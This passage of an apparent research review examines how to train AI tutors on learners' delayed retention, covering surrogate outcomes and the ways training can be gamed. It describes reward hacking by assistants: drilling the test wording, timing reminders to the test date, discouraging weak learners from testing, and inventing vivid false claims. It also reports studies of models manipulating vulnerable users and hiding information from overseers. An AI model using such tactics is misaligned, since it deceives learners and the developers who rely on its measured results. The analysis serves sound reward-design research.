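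EDUARDO avoids some of this by using a Llama model as a student that gets problems wrong because it can't solve them reliably, not because it was told to pretend. Its mistakes are still a language model's mistakes, though. The trained tutor also did well with a student played by a Gemini model that wasn't used in training, so it wasn't just exploiting the quirks of one student. However, those results were a judge's ratings of the teaching, not measurements of learning.

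The bigger difficulty for retention is that the simulated student has no memory outside the text in front of it. Its weights never change, so "learning" means only that the conversation contains something useful. Hiding the tutor's messages is a crude model of memory, in which the student instantly forgets everything it was told and perfectly remembers everything it wrote. People do tend to remember what they produce better than what they read, but they remember parts of both, and the training method doesn't model how they forget more of each over the following weeks.

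### Simulators fitted to real learners

A developer could also build the simulated student from the records of particular people. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a small language model on the records of many learners, then adapted a separate copy to each of 60 people (30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students). In chess, the copies predicted the player's move 51% of the time. GPT-5.4, prompted with the player's history, predicted it 23% of the time, and Maia2, a model built to predict human chess moves, 45%. In maths, the advantage over GPT-5.4 was small, at 64% against 61%.

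A simulated student used to train a tutor also has to respond to teaching. The team measured this by giving the simulator a mistake and some guidance, then checking whether it switched to the correct answer. It switched 91% of the time in chess and 92% in maths, compared with 72% and 71% for GPT-5.4.

A higher figure isn't clearly better here, because the measure compares the simulator's second answer with the correct one, not with what the person did after reading the guidance. For chess and maths, that comparison was impossible because a language model wrote the guidance afterwards and the players and students never saw it. A simulator that accepted every correction at once would score 100%, but it would be a poor model of most learners. The measure doesn't test what Adak and colleagues call interventional fidelity, which means that the simulated learner responds to different tutor actions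 as a real one would. This property matters most for a reward, since training consists of trying different actions and keeping the ones that appear to work.

Yang and colleagues then used their simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor saw a real player's bad move and wrote advice, and the simulator chose a new move. The reward depended on how much better the new move was, according to the chess program Stockfish. Eight competitive players rated the advice without knowing which tutor had written it.

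| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Rewarded through GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Rewarded through StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor got the best ratings, but the simulated student may not explain most of its advantage. Its reward also checked whether the advice described the board correctly and whether it followed the intended teaching style, while the GPT-5.4 reward checked neither. The biggest improvements were in accuracy and personalisation, which are close to what those checks measured. On the quality of guidance, where the simulator should matter most, the difference was 0.23 points on a five-point scale. A fairer comparison would add similar checks to the GPT-5.4 reward or remove them from the StudentSim reward. The ratings are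 also experts' opinions of the advice, and no one tested players' chess before and after they received it.

The team lists how learners acquire, retain and forget knowledge over many sessions as future work. A simulator would need to model all three before it could stand in for a learner who takes a test two weeks later.

### Training on people's results

In the closest study with real students, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an algorithm to choose practice problems but did not train the tutor's responses. They ran the study, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. They randomly assigned each student either to a fixed series of practice problems, from easy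 to hard, or to a series in which the algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem.

The algorithm extends Bayesian knowledge tracing. It estimates a student's starting level, their highest reachable level and how fast they learn, instead of making a yes-or-no estimate of mastery. It updates these estimates after every problem, using a language model's count of the student's serious attempts and its assessment of how they used the chatbot. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one with the best predicted result and assigns its first problem.

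At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person and without AI. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given the adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. The team attributes the gain to greater engagement, so the algorithm may have helped mainly by keeping students practising.

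The exam is much better evidence than a simulated test, and students had probably learned some of the material months earlier. But the exam was used only for evaluation. The algorithm chose problems to maximise the performance it predicted for the student, and the chatbot explained things the same way to everyone.

No published recipe appears to have trained a language model's replies on people's delayed test results. The three recipes described here all use a simulated student, with either an immediate test or a prediction of the next reply. SMART used a learning measure from real students, but that measure counted turns within a study session and contributed little to the training signal. In Adak and colleagues' survey of work up to August 2026, all the preference training and reinforcement learning described for tutors depends on judges, reward models or simulated learners.

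The quantity of data is one likely reason. A typical EDUARDO run goes through 25,600 conversations and about 410,000 test answers in 10 to 12 hours. It includes 16 conversations per problem, and the student starts each one from exactly the same point. The Taipei course took five months and produced one exam result for each student.

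## How can training use an outcome that arrives weeks later?

Training on people's own test results would avoid the weaknesses of simulated students, but those results arrive weeks after the conversation. A developer could test people sooner, but this works only if the early test favours the same teaching as the late one, which it didn't for blocked practice.

### The best method depends on the test date

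In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student then reread one passage for seven minutes and spent another seven writing down what they remembered of the other, without seeing it again. Students took the final test five minutes, two days or a week later.

| Time of final test | Recall after rereading | Recall after self-testing |
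|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

An assistant rewarded on the five-minute test would learn to have people reread its explanation. If the reward came from either of the later tests, it would learn to have them recall the explanation from memory.

In a second experiment, one group spent four periods reading a passage, while another spent one period reading it and three recalling it. The readers remembered more after five minutes (83% to 71%) but much less after a week (40% to 61%), even though they had read the passage about 14 times and the other group between three and four times. The readers had been more confident that they would remember it in a week, so preference labels, like the five-minute test, might well have favoured rereading.

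A one-week test can be too early as well. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). People studied the facts again after a gap of up to 105 days and took a final test 7 to 350 days after that. The best gap depended on the date of the test:

| Days from second session to test | Best gap between sessions (estimated) |
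|---|---|
| 7 | 3 days |
| 35 | 8 days |
| 70 | 12 days |
| 350 | 27 days |

Cepeda and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, in which $g$ is the gap and $t$ is the delay before the test, both in days:

$$\text{recall} = A\,(1 + 0.011\,t)^{-R}$$

$$A = 0.76 + 0.24\,e^{-0.017g}, \qquad R = 1 + 0.092\,\big(\ln(g+1) - 3.453\big)^2$$

Here $A$ is recall immediately after the second session, which is lower after a longer gap, and $R$ is the rate of forgetting, which is lowest for gaps of about a month. The formula gives 89% recall after a week for a three-day gap and 85% for a 27-day gap. After 350 days, it gives 11% for the three-day gap and 19% for the 27-day gap. A scheduler trained on one-week tests would therefore choose the three-day gap, and its learners would remember about 40% less a year later than if it had chosen the 27-day gap.

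Early and late results can also differ over whole courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take later courses that build on introductory calculus. All calculus students took the same exams, and the professors shared the marking. One professor ranked seventh for students' results in calculus and sixth in student ratings, but last for the same students' results in later courses. Students of more senior professors tended to do worse in calculus and better afterwards. Professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced ones may have taught more closely to it.

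The correlation of −0.68 between professors' rankings on current and later results makes the reversal look more certain than it is. The rankings come from smoothed estimates, and the underlying covariance, which corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.15, wasn't statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't establish that professors who raise current grades generally harm later results, but it gives no support for using current grades as a substitute for later ones.

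### What waiting costs

A late test may rank teaching methods correctly and still be a poor training signal, because each result is only a yes or a no. Suppose 72% of learners remember *avocat* after answer B and 70% after answer A. The usual standard for an experiment is a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of tests needed for each answer is then

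$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.72 \times 0.28 + 0.70 \times 0.30\big]}{(0.72 - 0.70)^2} \approx 8{,}000$$

If only half the learners take the test, the developer has to teach 16,000 people with each answer. The ten-point difference in the earlier examples (60% against 50%) would need only about 380 tests per answer, because halving the difference quadruples the number required.

Training doesn't require this much certainty about every word. If asking for a guess helps with most French words, a developer can pool results for thousands of words. But the individual labels would be very weak. If the developer paired one learner from each group and ignored ties, the better answer would win only 52% of the time.

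Training also has to use this one result for every message in the conversation. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) describes the classical credit-assignment problem, in which success or failure may depend on a long series of choices and nothing indicates which of them deserves the credit. Suppose an assistant sends twelve messages about *avocat*, and the learner remembers the word because of a single question. A simple form of reinforcement learning would make all twelve messages more likely. The eleven useless ones should also appear in conversations that fail, so their effects average out eventually, but this takes even more data. A French lesson or another chat during the two weeks can also affect what the learner remembers, which adds noise.

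By the time a learner's test result arrives, the developer may have replaced the assistant that taught them. The learner may also have talked to several newer versions before the test, so the result reflects those versions' teaching too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common problem for online platforms, where many long experiments test a product that keeps changing. The developer can reweight old results for a new assistant, but this becomes less reliable the more the new assistant's answers differ from the old one's.

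Reinforcement learning normally alternates between collecting results and updating the model, so the delay recurs in every round. One hundred rounds with a two-week test in each would take almost four years. A developer could use a few very large rounds instead, but the assistant would have few chances to try something, see the result and improve.

### Predicting the late result

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome. For an assistant, the early measurements might be the user's scores on a quiz at the end of the conversation and another the next day, and the time taken to answer.

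The method needs an old dataset that contains both early and late results. From this, the developer estimates the surrogate index, which is the average late result $Y$ for people with early results $s$ and background $x$:

$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,]$$

The developer then gives new learners answer A or B at random, collects only their early results and compares the average predictions:

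$$\text{estimated effect} = E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{got } B] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{got } A]$$

For example, each extra point on the next-day quiz might be associated with 0.6 extra points on a test three months later. If B raises quiz scores by five points, the estimated effect after three months is three points.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme that California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In a randomised trial in Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to estimate that effect from the early ones, using data from three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments relate to long-term employment.

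| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect. Assuming that the effect so far would continue would have given almost twice the true figure. The index's standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the real long-term result, because the index leaves out changes in employment that the early data can't predict. Smaller errors would be useful for noisy memory tests.

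The team could tell that six quarters were enough only because it could compare them with nine years of data. An estimate from one quarter would have been far too low. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. No such library seems to exist yet for AI assistants' explanations.

### How a surrogate chooses the worse method

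The surrogate index gives the right estimate under three assumptions. New learners must get A or B at random, or for reasons the developer can adjust for. Among learners with the same early results and background, the late result must not depend on which answer they got, an assumption called surrogacy. And early results must predict late ones the same way for new learners as in the old dataset, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

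Rereading violates surrogacy. Suppose a developer uses the five-minute test as the surrogate and finds in old data that each extra point on it is associated with 0.8 extra points a week later. In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, rereaders scored 12 points higher than self-testers at five minutes, so the developer would predict a lead of about 10 points after a week. Instead, the rereaders scored 21 points lower. Their group's recall was 52% lower after a week than at five minutes, compared with only 14% lower for the self-testers. A better estimate than 0.8 wouldn't help, since any positive number would still put rereading first.

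Athey and colleagues show that the size of this error depends on how much the two groups' late results differ among people with the same early results, and on how much the groups' early results overlap. Quiz scores after two explanations of *avocat* would overlap heavily, so almost all of any hidden difference in forgetting would become error in the reward.

The developer can't detect the problem from the data the method normally uses. The old dataset has late results but doesn't record who got which answer, and the new experiment records who got which answer but has no late results.

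An unmeasured trait such as keenness can also mislead the index, because keen learners tend to do well on both tests. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how an intervention can then improve the early measure but worsen the late one. Suppose half of the learners are keen and will remember *avocat* for months whatever the assistant does. A new explanation raises the keen learners' quiz scores by ten points but lowers the casual learners' scores by four. The average score rises by three points, but the casual learners, the only ones whose long-term memory could change, have learned less. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for unmeasured traits, but no correction of this kind would fix the five-minute test, because there the treatment itself changed how fast people forgot.

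Comparability can fail once a developer starts to optimise the surrogate. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60. If the platform starts sending a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60 in the same way. Athey and colleagues point out that using several different early tests makes this failure less likely, because optimising for one test won't necessarily raise scores on the others.

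### How often early results mislead

Online platforms have more experience with surrogates than educational researchers do. Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that effects rarely change direction between a short experiment and a long one. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the same outcome.

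These experiments mostly measured whether users returned and how active they were, not what they remembered. The cases where short-term and long-term results disagreed are also worrying for teaching, because they often involved the quality of content. When Facebook switched off filters against clickbait and similar material for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. For memory, the simplest surrogate would be an immediate test, but immediate tests failed for rereading.

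An imperfect surrogate may be worth using if it lets a developer try many more ideas. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, faster testing is worth more than the extra reliability of waiting. The choice of surrogate matters too. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to train a policy for raising revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. But a policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform existing practice.

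### A memory model as the surrogate

A memory model can serve as the surrogate index by predicting recall three months later from a learner's first few reviews. The developer would have a reward within days and could revise it as more reviews came in.

Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment gives a rough idea of how well this could work. Suppose a developer had only the two-day results and extended them to a week with the two simple forgetting curves used earlier, the exponential and the power law $1/(1+t/s)$:

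| Recall at one week | Rereading | Self-testing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 12% | 26% | 14 points |
| Power law | 25% | 38% | 13 points |
| Actual | 42% | 56% | 14 points |

Both curves predict far too much forgetting, but they rank self-testing above rereading by about the right margin. A reward used only to choose between the two methods could still work despite this error, so a two-day wait would have been enough for this comparison. The five-minute results would have been useless, because from them both curves would rank rereading first and predict that people remember almost nothing after a week.

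A memory model trained on many reviews might still not be enough to predict recall a year later. Cepeda and colleagues found that the best gap between study sessions grew with the delay before the test but shrank as a share of that delay. They simulated two established memory models and couldn't get either to reproduce these results. A reward from a model with this flaw could favour the wrong schedule, however many reviews the model was trained on. Surrogacy can also fail here, because most memory models don't account for how the word was explained.

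### Dividing the result among decisions

Researchers on tutoring systems have worked on a different part of the problem, which is how to turn one late result into a separate reward for each decision. They assume that the late result $R$ is the sum of hidden rewards for each step:

$$R \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the student's situation at step $t$, and $a_t$ is what the tutor did. We can learn how to divide the sum only by comparing many conversations. If students pass the test after an explanation and a guessing question, but fail after the explanation alone, the question should get the credit.

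One method estimates a reward for each step from the delayed outcome, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar estimates to similar situations. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Capturing Evolving Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2026) explains that the method treats each hidden reward as normally distributed and looks for the values that best add up to the observed results. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on those values. Azizsoltani et al. (2019), in *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-Existent*, tested this on nine computer games with known step-by-step rewards. In seven, policies trained on the inferred rewards were at least as good as those trained on the true rewards. In e-learning and healthcare, they were better than policies trained on the delayed rewards.

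*InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks* (2021) instead uses a neural network to estimate the hidden rewards. The paper tests this on a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a cart. A program trained only on the total score at the end never fully mastered the task, while one trained on InferNet's estimates did as well as one trained on the true reward at every step. But the task gives one point per step whatever the program does, which is about the easiest reward to infer.

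Credit for a teaching outcome is harder to divide among steps. If the assistant always asks for a guess just before explaining, no amount of data can separate the effects of the two steps. Summing rewards for individual steps also misses the effects of combinations, such as a hint that helps only if the learner then gets time to think. The inferred rewards can also be confounded, like any other estimate from a log.

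Islam applies the same idea to imitation in one of his methods, which ranks whole tutoring sessions by outcome and converts the ranks into a weight for each decision, so that a policy doesn't copy everything a successful student did. The method predicted the decisions in old data better than earlier imitation methods, but the policy in his classroom trial didn't use it.

None of these methods removes the initial wait, because they all need delayed outcomes to learn from. Once fitted, the model can reward new conversations immediately, but it is then a surrogate and can fail for the same reasons as other surrogates.

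### Showing raters the consequences

Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), raters see the simulated outcome of a purchase before they judge a shopping chatbot's advice. Each rater picks the better of two conversations, and these choices become the labels for ordinary preference training.

Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and the outcomes and generated the ratings, producing 10,000 training labels for each kind of advice. The team then had 200 people shop with the help of two versions of the smaller Llama-3-8B, one trained on judgements made with hindsight and the other on judgements made before the outcome was known.

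| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The team measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product. People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so a developer using only immediate ratings would have had little reason to prefer the better one.

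The benefit extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the hindsight version 0.50.

To use this for retention, a developer could show raters two explanations of *avocat* along with the simulated result of a test two weeks later. But the simulator would then have to judge the explanations themselves, which removes the protection that RLHS had in the shop. A language model's training data probably covers the benefits of self-testing, so the model might correctly predict that self-testing beats rereading. It has much less evidence to use when two explanations differ only in wording or examples, and raters who see a confident but wrong prediction may give worse labels than they would without it.

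### Checking the surrogate with late tests

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments, and that even a few are very useful. A developer could give every learner an early test and a random sample of them a late test as well. The late results would show whether the surrogate's predictions are too high for one way of teaching and too low for another, and the developer could then correct the reward.

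Finding large errors would take relatively few late tests. If 61% of self-testers and 40% of rereaders remember a word after a week, about 85 late tests for each method would usually be enough to detect the difference. Confirming a two-point difference would take about 8,000. A developer could therefore check broad choices, such as whether to ask for a guess first, but not every small change in wording.

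The checks should include methods that look bad at first. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually stop experiments early when the first results are very poor, which leaves little evidence about what would have happened later. Under that policy, a developer who relied on the five-minute test could have dropped self-testing before finding out that it worked better.

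## How could an assistant raise measured retention without teaching well?

A delayed test with real learners avoids the errors of a surrogate, but it covers only a small part of what a developer wants people to learn. Training strengthens any habit that raises the score, whether or not the assistant intends to raise it, and good teaching is only one way to do so.

An assistant games the test when learners pass it without having learned what the developer wanted, such as how to read *avocat* in a newspaper. It games the outcome model when the model predicts that learners will pass a test they would fail. Giving learners the real test would expose the model's wrong prediction, but it wouldn't reveal that the test had been gamed, because they would still pass.

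### Ways to raise the score

The easiest way is to choose what people learn. An assistant that suggests words to study can favour ones the learner already knows, or ones like *visite*, which English speakers remember easily. Subtracting a pretest score removes the credit for known words but not the advantage of easy ones. A word that goes from 20% recall to 80% raises the score more than one that goes from 0% to 30%, even if the learner needs the harder word more. An assistant that runs its own pretest could also lower the starting score by asking confusing questions.

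*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem when a language model had to write tests and then code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass.

The assistant can also drill the learner on the exact wording of the test. If the test always asks "What does *avocat* mean?", the assistant can repeat that question until the learner answers automatically. It neglects anything the test doesn't cover, such as pronunciation or when French speakers would use a different word, because teaching those things earns no reward.

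Reminders can produce a high score with very little teaching. Suppose a learner's memory of *avocat* has a half-life of seven days, giving 25% recall at the two-week test. A reminder on day 13 would raise it to 91%, even if it did nothing to slow later forgetting. Four weeks after the reminder, recall would be down to 6%. The reminder's timing suits the test date instead of the learner's memory. Excessive reminders also take up time that the reward doesn't count. Banning reminders would still be a mistake, because well-spaced reviews help people remember.

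An assistant could also raise the average score by discouraging people who are likely to fail from taking the test, for instance by asking questions far above their level or changing the subject whenever they struggle. The obvious solution is to count a missed test as a failure, but that would reward the assistant for getting people to take the test, whether or not they have learned anything.

Finally, a vivid claim can be easier to remember than an accurate one. An assistant could falsely say that Parisian lawyers used to take their fees in avocados, which might help a learner remember that *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". No experiment appears to have measured how often training on recall would produce such claims, but Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot started inventing product features when that improved its ratings.

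### Gaming the outcome model

An assistant can raise an outcome model's prediction without helping the learner remember more. For example, half-life regression ignores the timing of earlier practice, so the assistant could lengthen the predicted half-life of *avocat* by explaining the word and immediately asking for its meaning five times.

If the model predicts retention from the text of an explanation, the wording can skew its predictions. Suppose that, in the old data, explanations containing the phrase "an easy trick" happened to precede good results. Training could then make the assistant add the phrase everywhere, although it teaches nothing. Such errors matter most where predictions are highest, because training pushes the assistant towards explanations with high predictions. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites a finding that rewards do the most harm when they are wrong in their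 high-scoring range.

An imperfect outcome model can still be useful. To train the chess tutor, Yang and colleagues used a version of their simulator fitted to players in general, so that the tutor's advice wouldn't depend on one person's quirks.

Developers also need a measure for choosing between outcome models, and a bad model can do well on that measure. The *SRS Benchmark* includes an entry, RMSE-BINS-EXPLOIT, built to demonstrate this. It exploits the calibration error, which compares average predictions with recall rates in groups of similar reviews. The entry tracks each group and chooses predictions that keep the two close.

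For example, users might have recalled nine of ten cards in one group, and the entry's predictions for those cards might also add up to nine. The entry then predicts 1 for a card the user forgets and 0 for a card the user remembers. Both totals are now ten, so the measured error is zero, even though the last two predictions were completely wrong.

This entry has the lowest grouped error in the benchmark, 0.0135, against 0.0250 for the best real model. But its log loss is 4.6, the same as a model that always gave the actual outcome a 1% chance. AUC doesn't detect the trick, since the entry scores 0.655, higher than half-life regression at 0.637.

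Open Spaced Repetition's *FSRS vs SM-17*, which compares FSRS with the algorithm behind the flashcard program SuperMemo, includes a similar entry. The comparison's Universal Metric groups reviews by another model's predictions. The entry, called ADVERSARIAL, uses those predictions to select whichever of 11 possible answers between 0 and 1 has the lowest expected error, without access to the review's result. On data from 19 users, its error on this metric was 0.0011, compared with 0.0287 for FSRS-6, the best entry not designed to exploit the metric. Its log loss was 3.66, about ten times that of FSRS-6.

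The project then added a revised metric, which groups reviews by how far two models disagree and scores each model by its worst result against any other, and ADVERSARIAL came last on it. The maintainers don't consider such exploits a practical concern for their comparison, because the code is public and they report several measures. Public code would be less useful for checking an assistant, since nobody can find a trick by reading billions of weights. Reporting several measures would still help, because both entries could be detected by their log loss.

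### A teaching metric that rewards repetition

A reward can also favour bad teaching even when every part of it looks reasonable. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) introduces a metric for how well a tutor adapts its lesson plans to a learner. Each plan has five activities, and the tutor makes five decisions about each one, such as how difficult the content is and how much support to give. The metric compares each decision with what learning theories recommend for that learner, scores it from −1 to +1, and averages the 25 scores.

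For an activity $a_i$ and a learner description $c$, the plan's score is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} f(a_i, c)$$

The function $f$ scores each activity independently of the others, and $c$ stays the same throughout the plan, so the activity that scores highest at the start also scores highest in every later position. Suppose practice scores 0.6 for a certain learner, explanation 0.4 and applying the idea somewhere new 0.2. A plan with one explanation, three rounds of practice and one new application averages 0.48. Five rounds of practice average 0.6 and therefore rank higher, because the metric doesn't account for what the learner gains from earlier activities.

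The researchers scored lesson plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro for 2,000 invented learners and picked the 30 with the lowest scores. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 589 plans rewritten to get the highest possible score. On those 30 cases, the average score rose from +0.05 to +0.42. Thirty-one educators, who didn't know what had changed, rated the original plans 4.46 out of 5 and the new ones 3.03. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

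The fine-tuned model made the same choices for all five activities in every plan, including the plans for 200 learners it hadn't seen in training. It gave all 200 of those learners the same type of thinking task. The score for choosing the task type fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall average rose because the scores for the other four decisions improved.

The fall in ratings probably has more than one cause. The training data paired each choice with a stock description, and the model copied 748 of its 750 descriptions word for word. Educators gave an average rating of 2.2 when they complained about repetition and still only 3.2 when they didn't, so the generic descriptions may have lowered the ratings too. The original ratings also had no detectable relationship with the metric, perhaps because 90% of them were 4 or 5. The study therefore doesn't show that a good measure became a bad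 one, though it is more convincing evidence that the highest-scoring plan was bad.

Rescoring the plans to allow for a learner who improves during the plan only partly fixed the metric. The repetitive plans still scored higher, though their advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. Models fine-tuned on examples that corrected only one type of decision and kept the variety achieved at most about a third of the full increase in score.

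A delayed test avoids this flaw because it measures the combined effect of all the activities. But the flaw could return if a developer replaced the test with the average of separate predictions for each message.

### Teachers under incentives

Schools have much longer experience with rewards based on test scores. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) describes a trial in western Kenya in which a Dutch charity randomly chose 50 of 100 primary schools for a two-year prize scheme. If a school's pupils did well or improved enough on government exams, its teachers won household goods or a suit, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. Nearly half of the 50 schools won prizes.

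The table gives the effects in the second year, when teachers understood the scheme better. The charity also gave pupils its own exam, which didn't count towards the prizes.

| Outcome | Effect of the scheme |
|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Pupils taking the government exam | +7.0 percentage points |
| Score on the government exam | +0.14 standard deviations |
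| Score on the charity's exam | −0.02 standard deviations |
| Headmasters reporting extra test preparation | +7.4 percentage points |
| Teacher attendance | +0.2 percentage points |

About two-thirds of the improvement on the prize formula came from more pupils taking the exam. To stop schools from excluding weak pupils, the charity gave absent pupils 15 out of 100 in most subjects, but guessing would probably have earned them 25. So schools could raise their score by getting a pupil to the exam, even if the pupil had learned nothing. An assistant that lost reward for every missing test would have a similar incentive to pester people to take the tests.

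Pupils in the prize schools also improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones, probably because teachers had told them never to leave a question unanswered. The charity's exam that year mostly used fill-in-the-blank questions. Their advantage on the prize formula disappeared in the year after the scheme ended.

Glewwe and colleagues can't rule out moderate gains in real learning, and the difference between the effects on the two exams wasn't statistically significant. In a similar trial in India, students improved on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding, and even in subjects that earned no reward. Test-based rewards therefore don't always produce narrow learning. In Kentucky, however, scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards and by much less on another test.

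Some teachers have raised test scores by cheating. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, examined pupils' answers on Chicago's standardised tests from the 1990s. They looked for classes with a sudden rise in scores that faded the next year, and for improbable patterns such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of hard questions. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4–5% of classrooms a year. Their method missed most moderate cheating, catching only 4% of simulated cases in which someone corrected three answers for a quarter of the class.

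In 2002, the school system retested over 100 classes under conditions that prevented cheating. The classes most strongly suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year's scores, about twice the city average. On the retest a few weeks later, their gain fell to 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but normal answer patterns kept their gains, which were 20.6 points on the original test and 21.1 on the retest. A controlled retest can therefore expose false gains without penalising good teachers.

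Cheating also varied with how the tests were used and given. It rose in low-scoring classes after the city began using the results to put schools on probation and hold pupils back a year. Classes that combined two year groups, and so took two different versions of the test, were 65% less likely to have a teacher who cheated. Teachers who tested their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. A developer should therefore use a separate system to write, deliver and mark the memory test, so that the assistant can't leak answers or mark generously.

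### Judging outcomes or judging steps

Some researchers want developers to reward assistants for longer-term results. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that support users' well-being, argues that preference training favours replies that feel supportive at the time, while developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes. Others worry that rewarding distant outcomes gives an assistant more ways to earn reward by influencing the user. An assistant rewarded for what users remember could raise retention by making them anxious about forgetting or persuading them to study far more than they wanted.

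In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately. A good average score could hide this. Because the reward was user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, avoiding rewards based on distant outcomes wouldn't prevent the problem.

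One alternative is process supervision, in which someone judges each step instead of the final result. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is a strict version. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it:

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

An early action can therefore earn reward by setting up a trick later on. MONA gives the action credit only for

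$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens.

In the coding experiment, the model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward than the one trained normally, but its code did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan using only its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that using nationality would improve the score. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone, which MONA prevented. The normally trained model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

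The protection disappeared when the overseer made its estimate by letting a frozen model finish the task and measuring the result. The model in training learned to pass the nationality to the frozen model in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether the overseer thinks a plan is good, not on the plan's real consequences. That would rule out a retention reward, since a learner's test result is a real consequence.

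One reason to use the result anyway is that step-by-step judgements bring back the raters' errors. The Harvard students felt they had learned less from the classes that taught them more. Trained judges may not do much better at choosing between competent explanations. When the 31 educators rated the original lesson plans, they agreed with one another no more than chance would produce. Liang and colleagues add that an assistant can influence what people expect to happen. When they repeated their shopping experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction but made the real outcomes worse.

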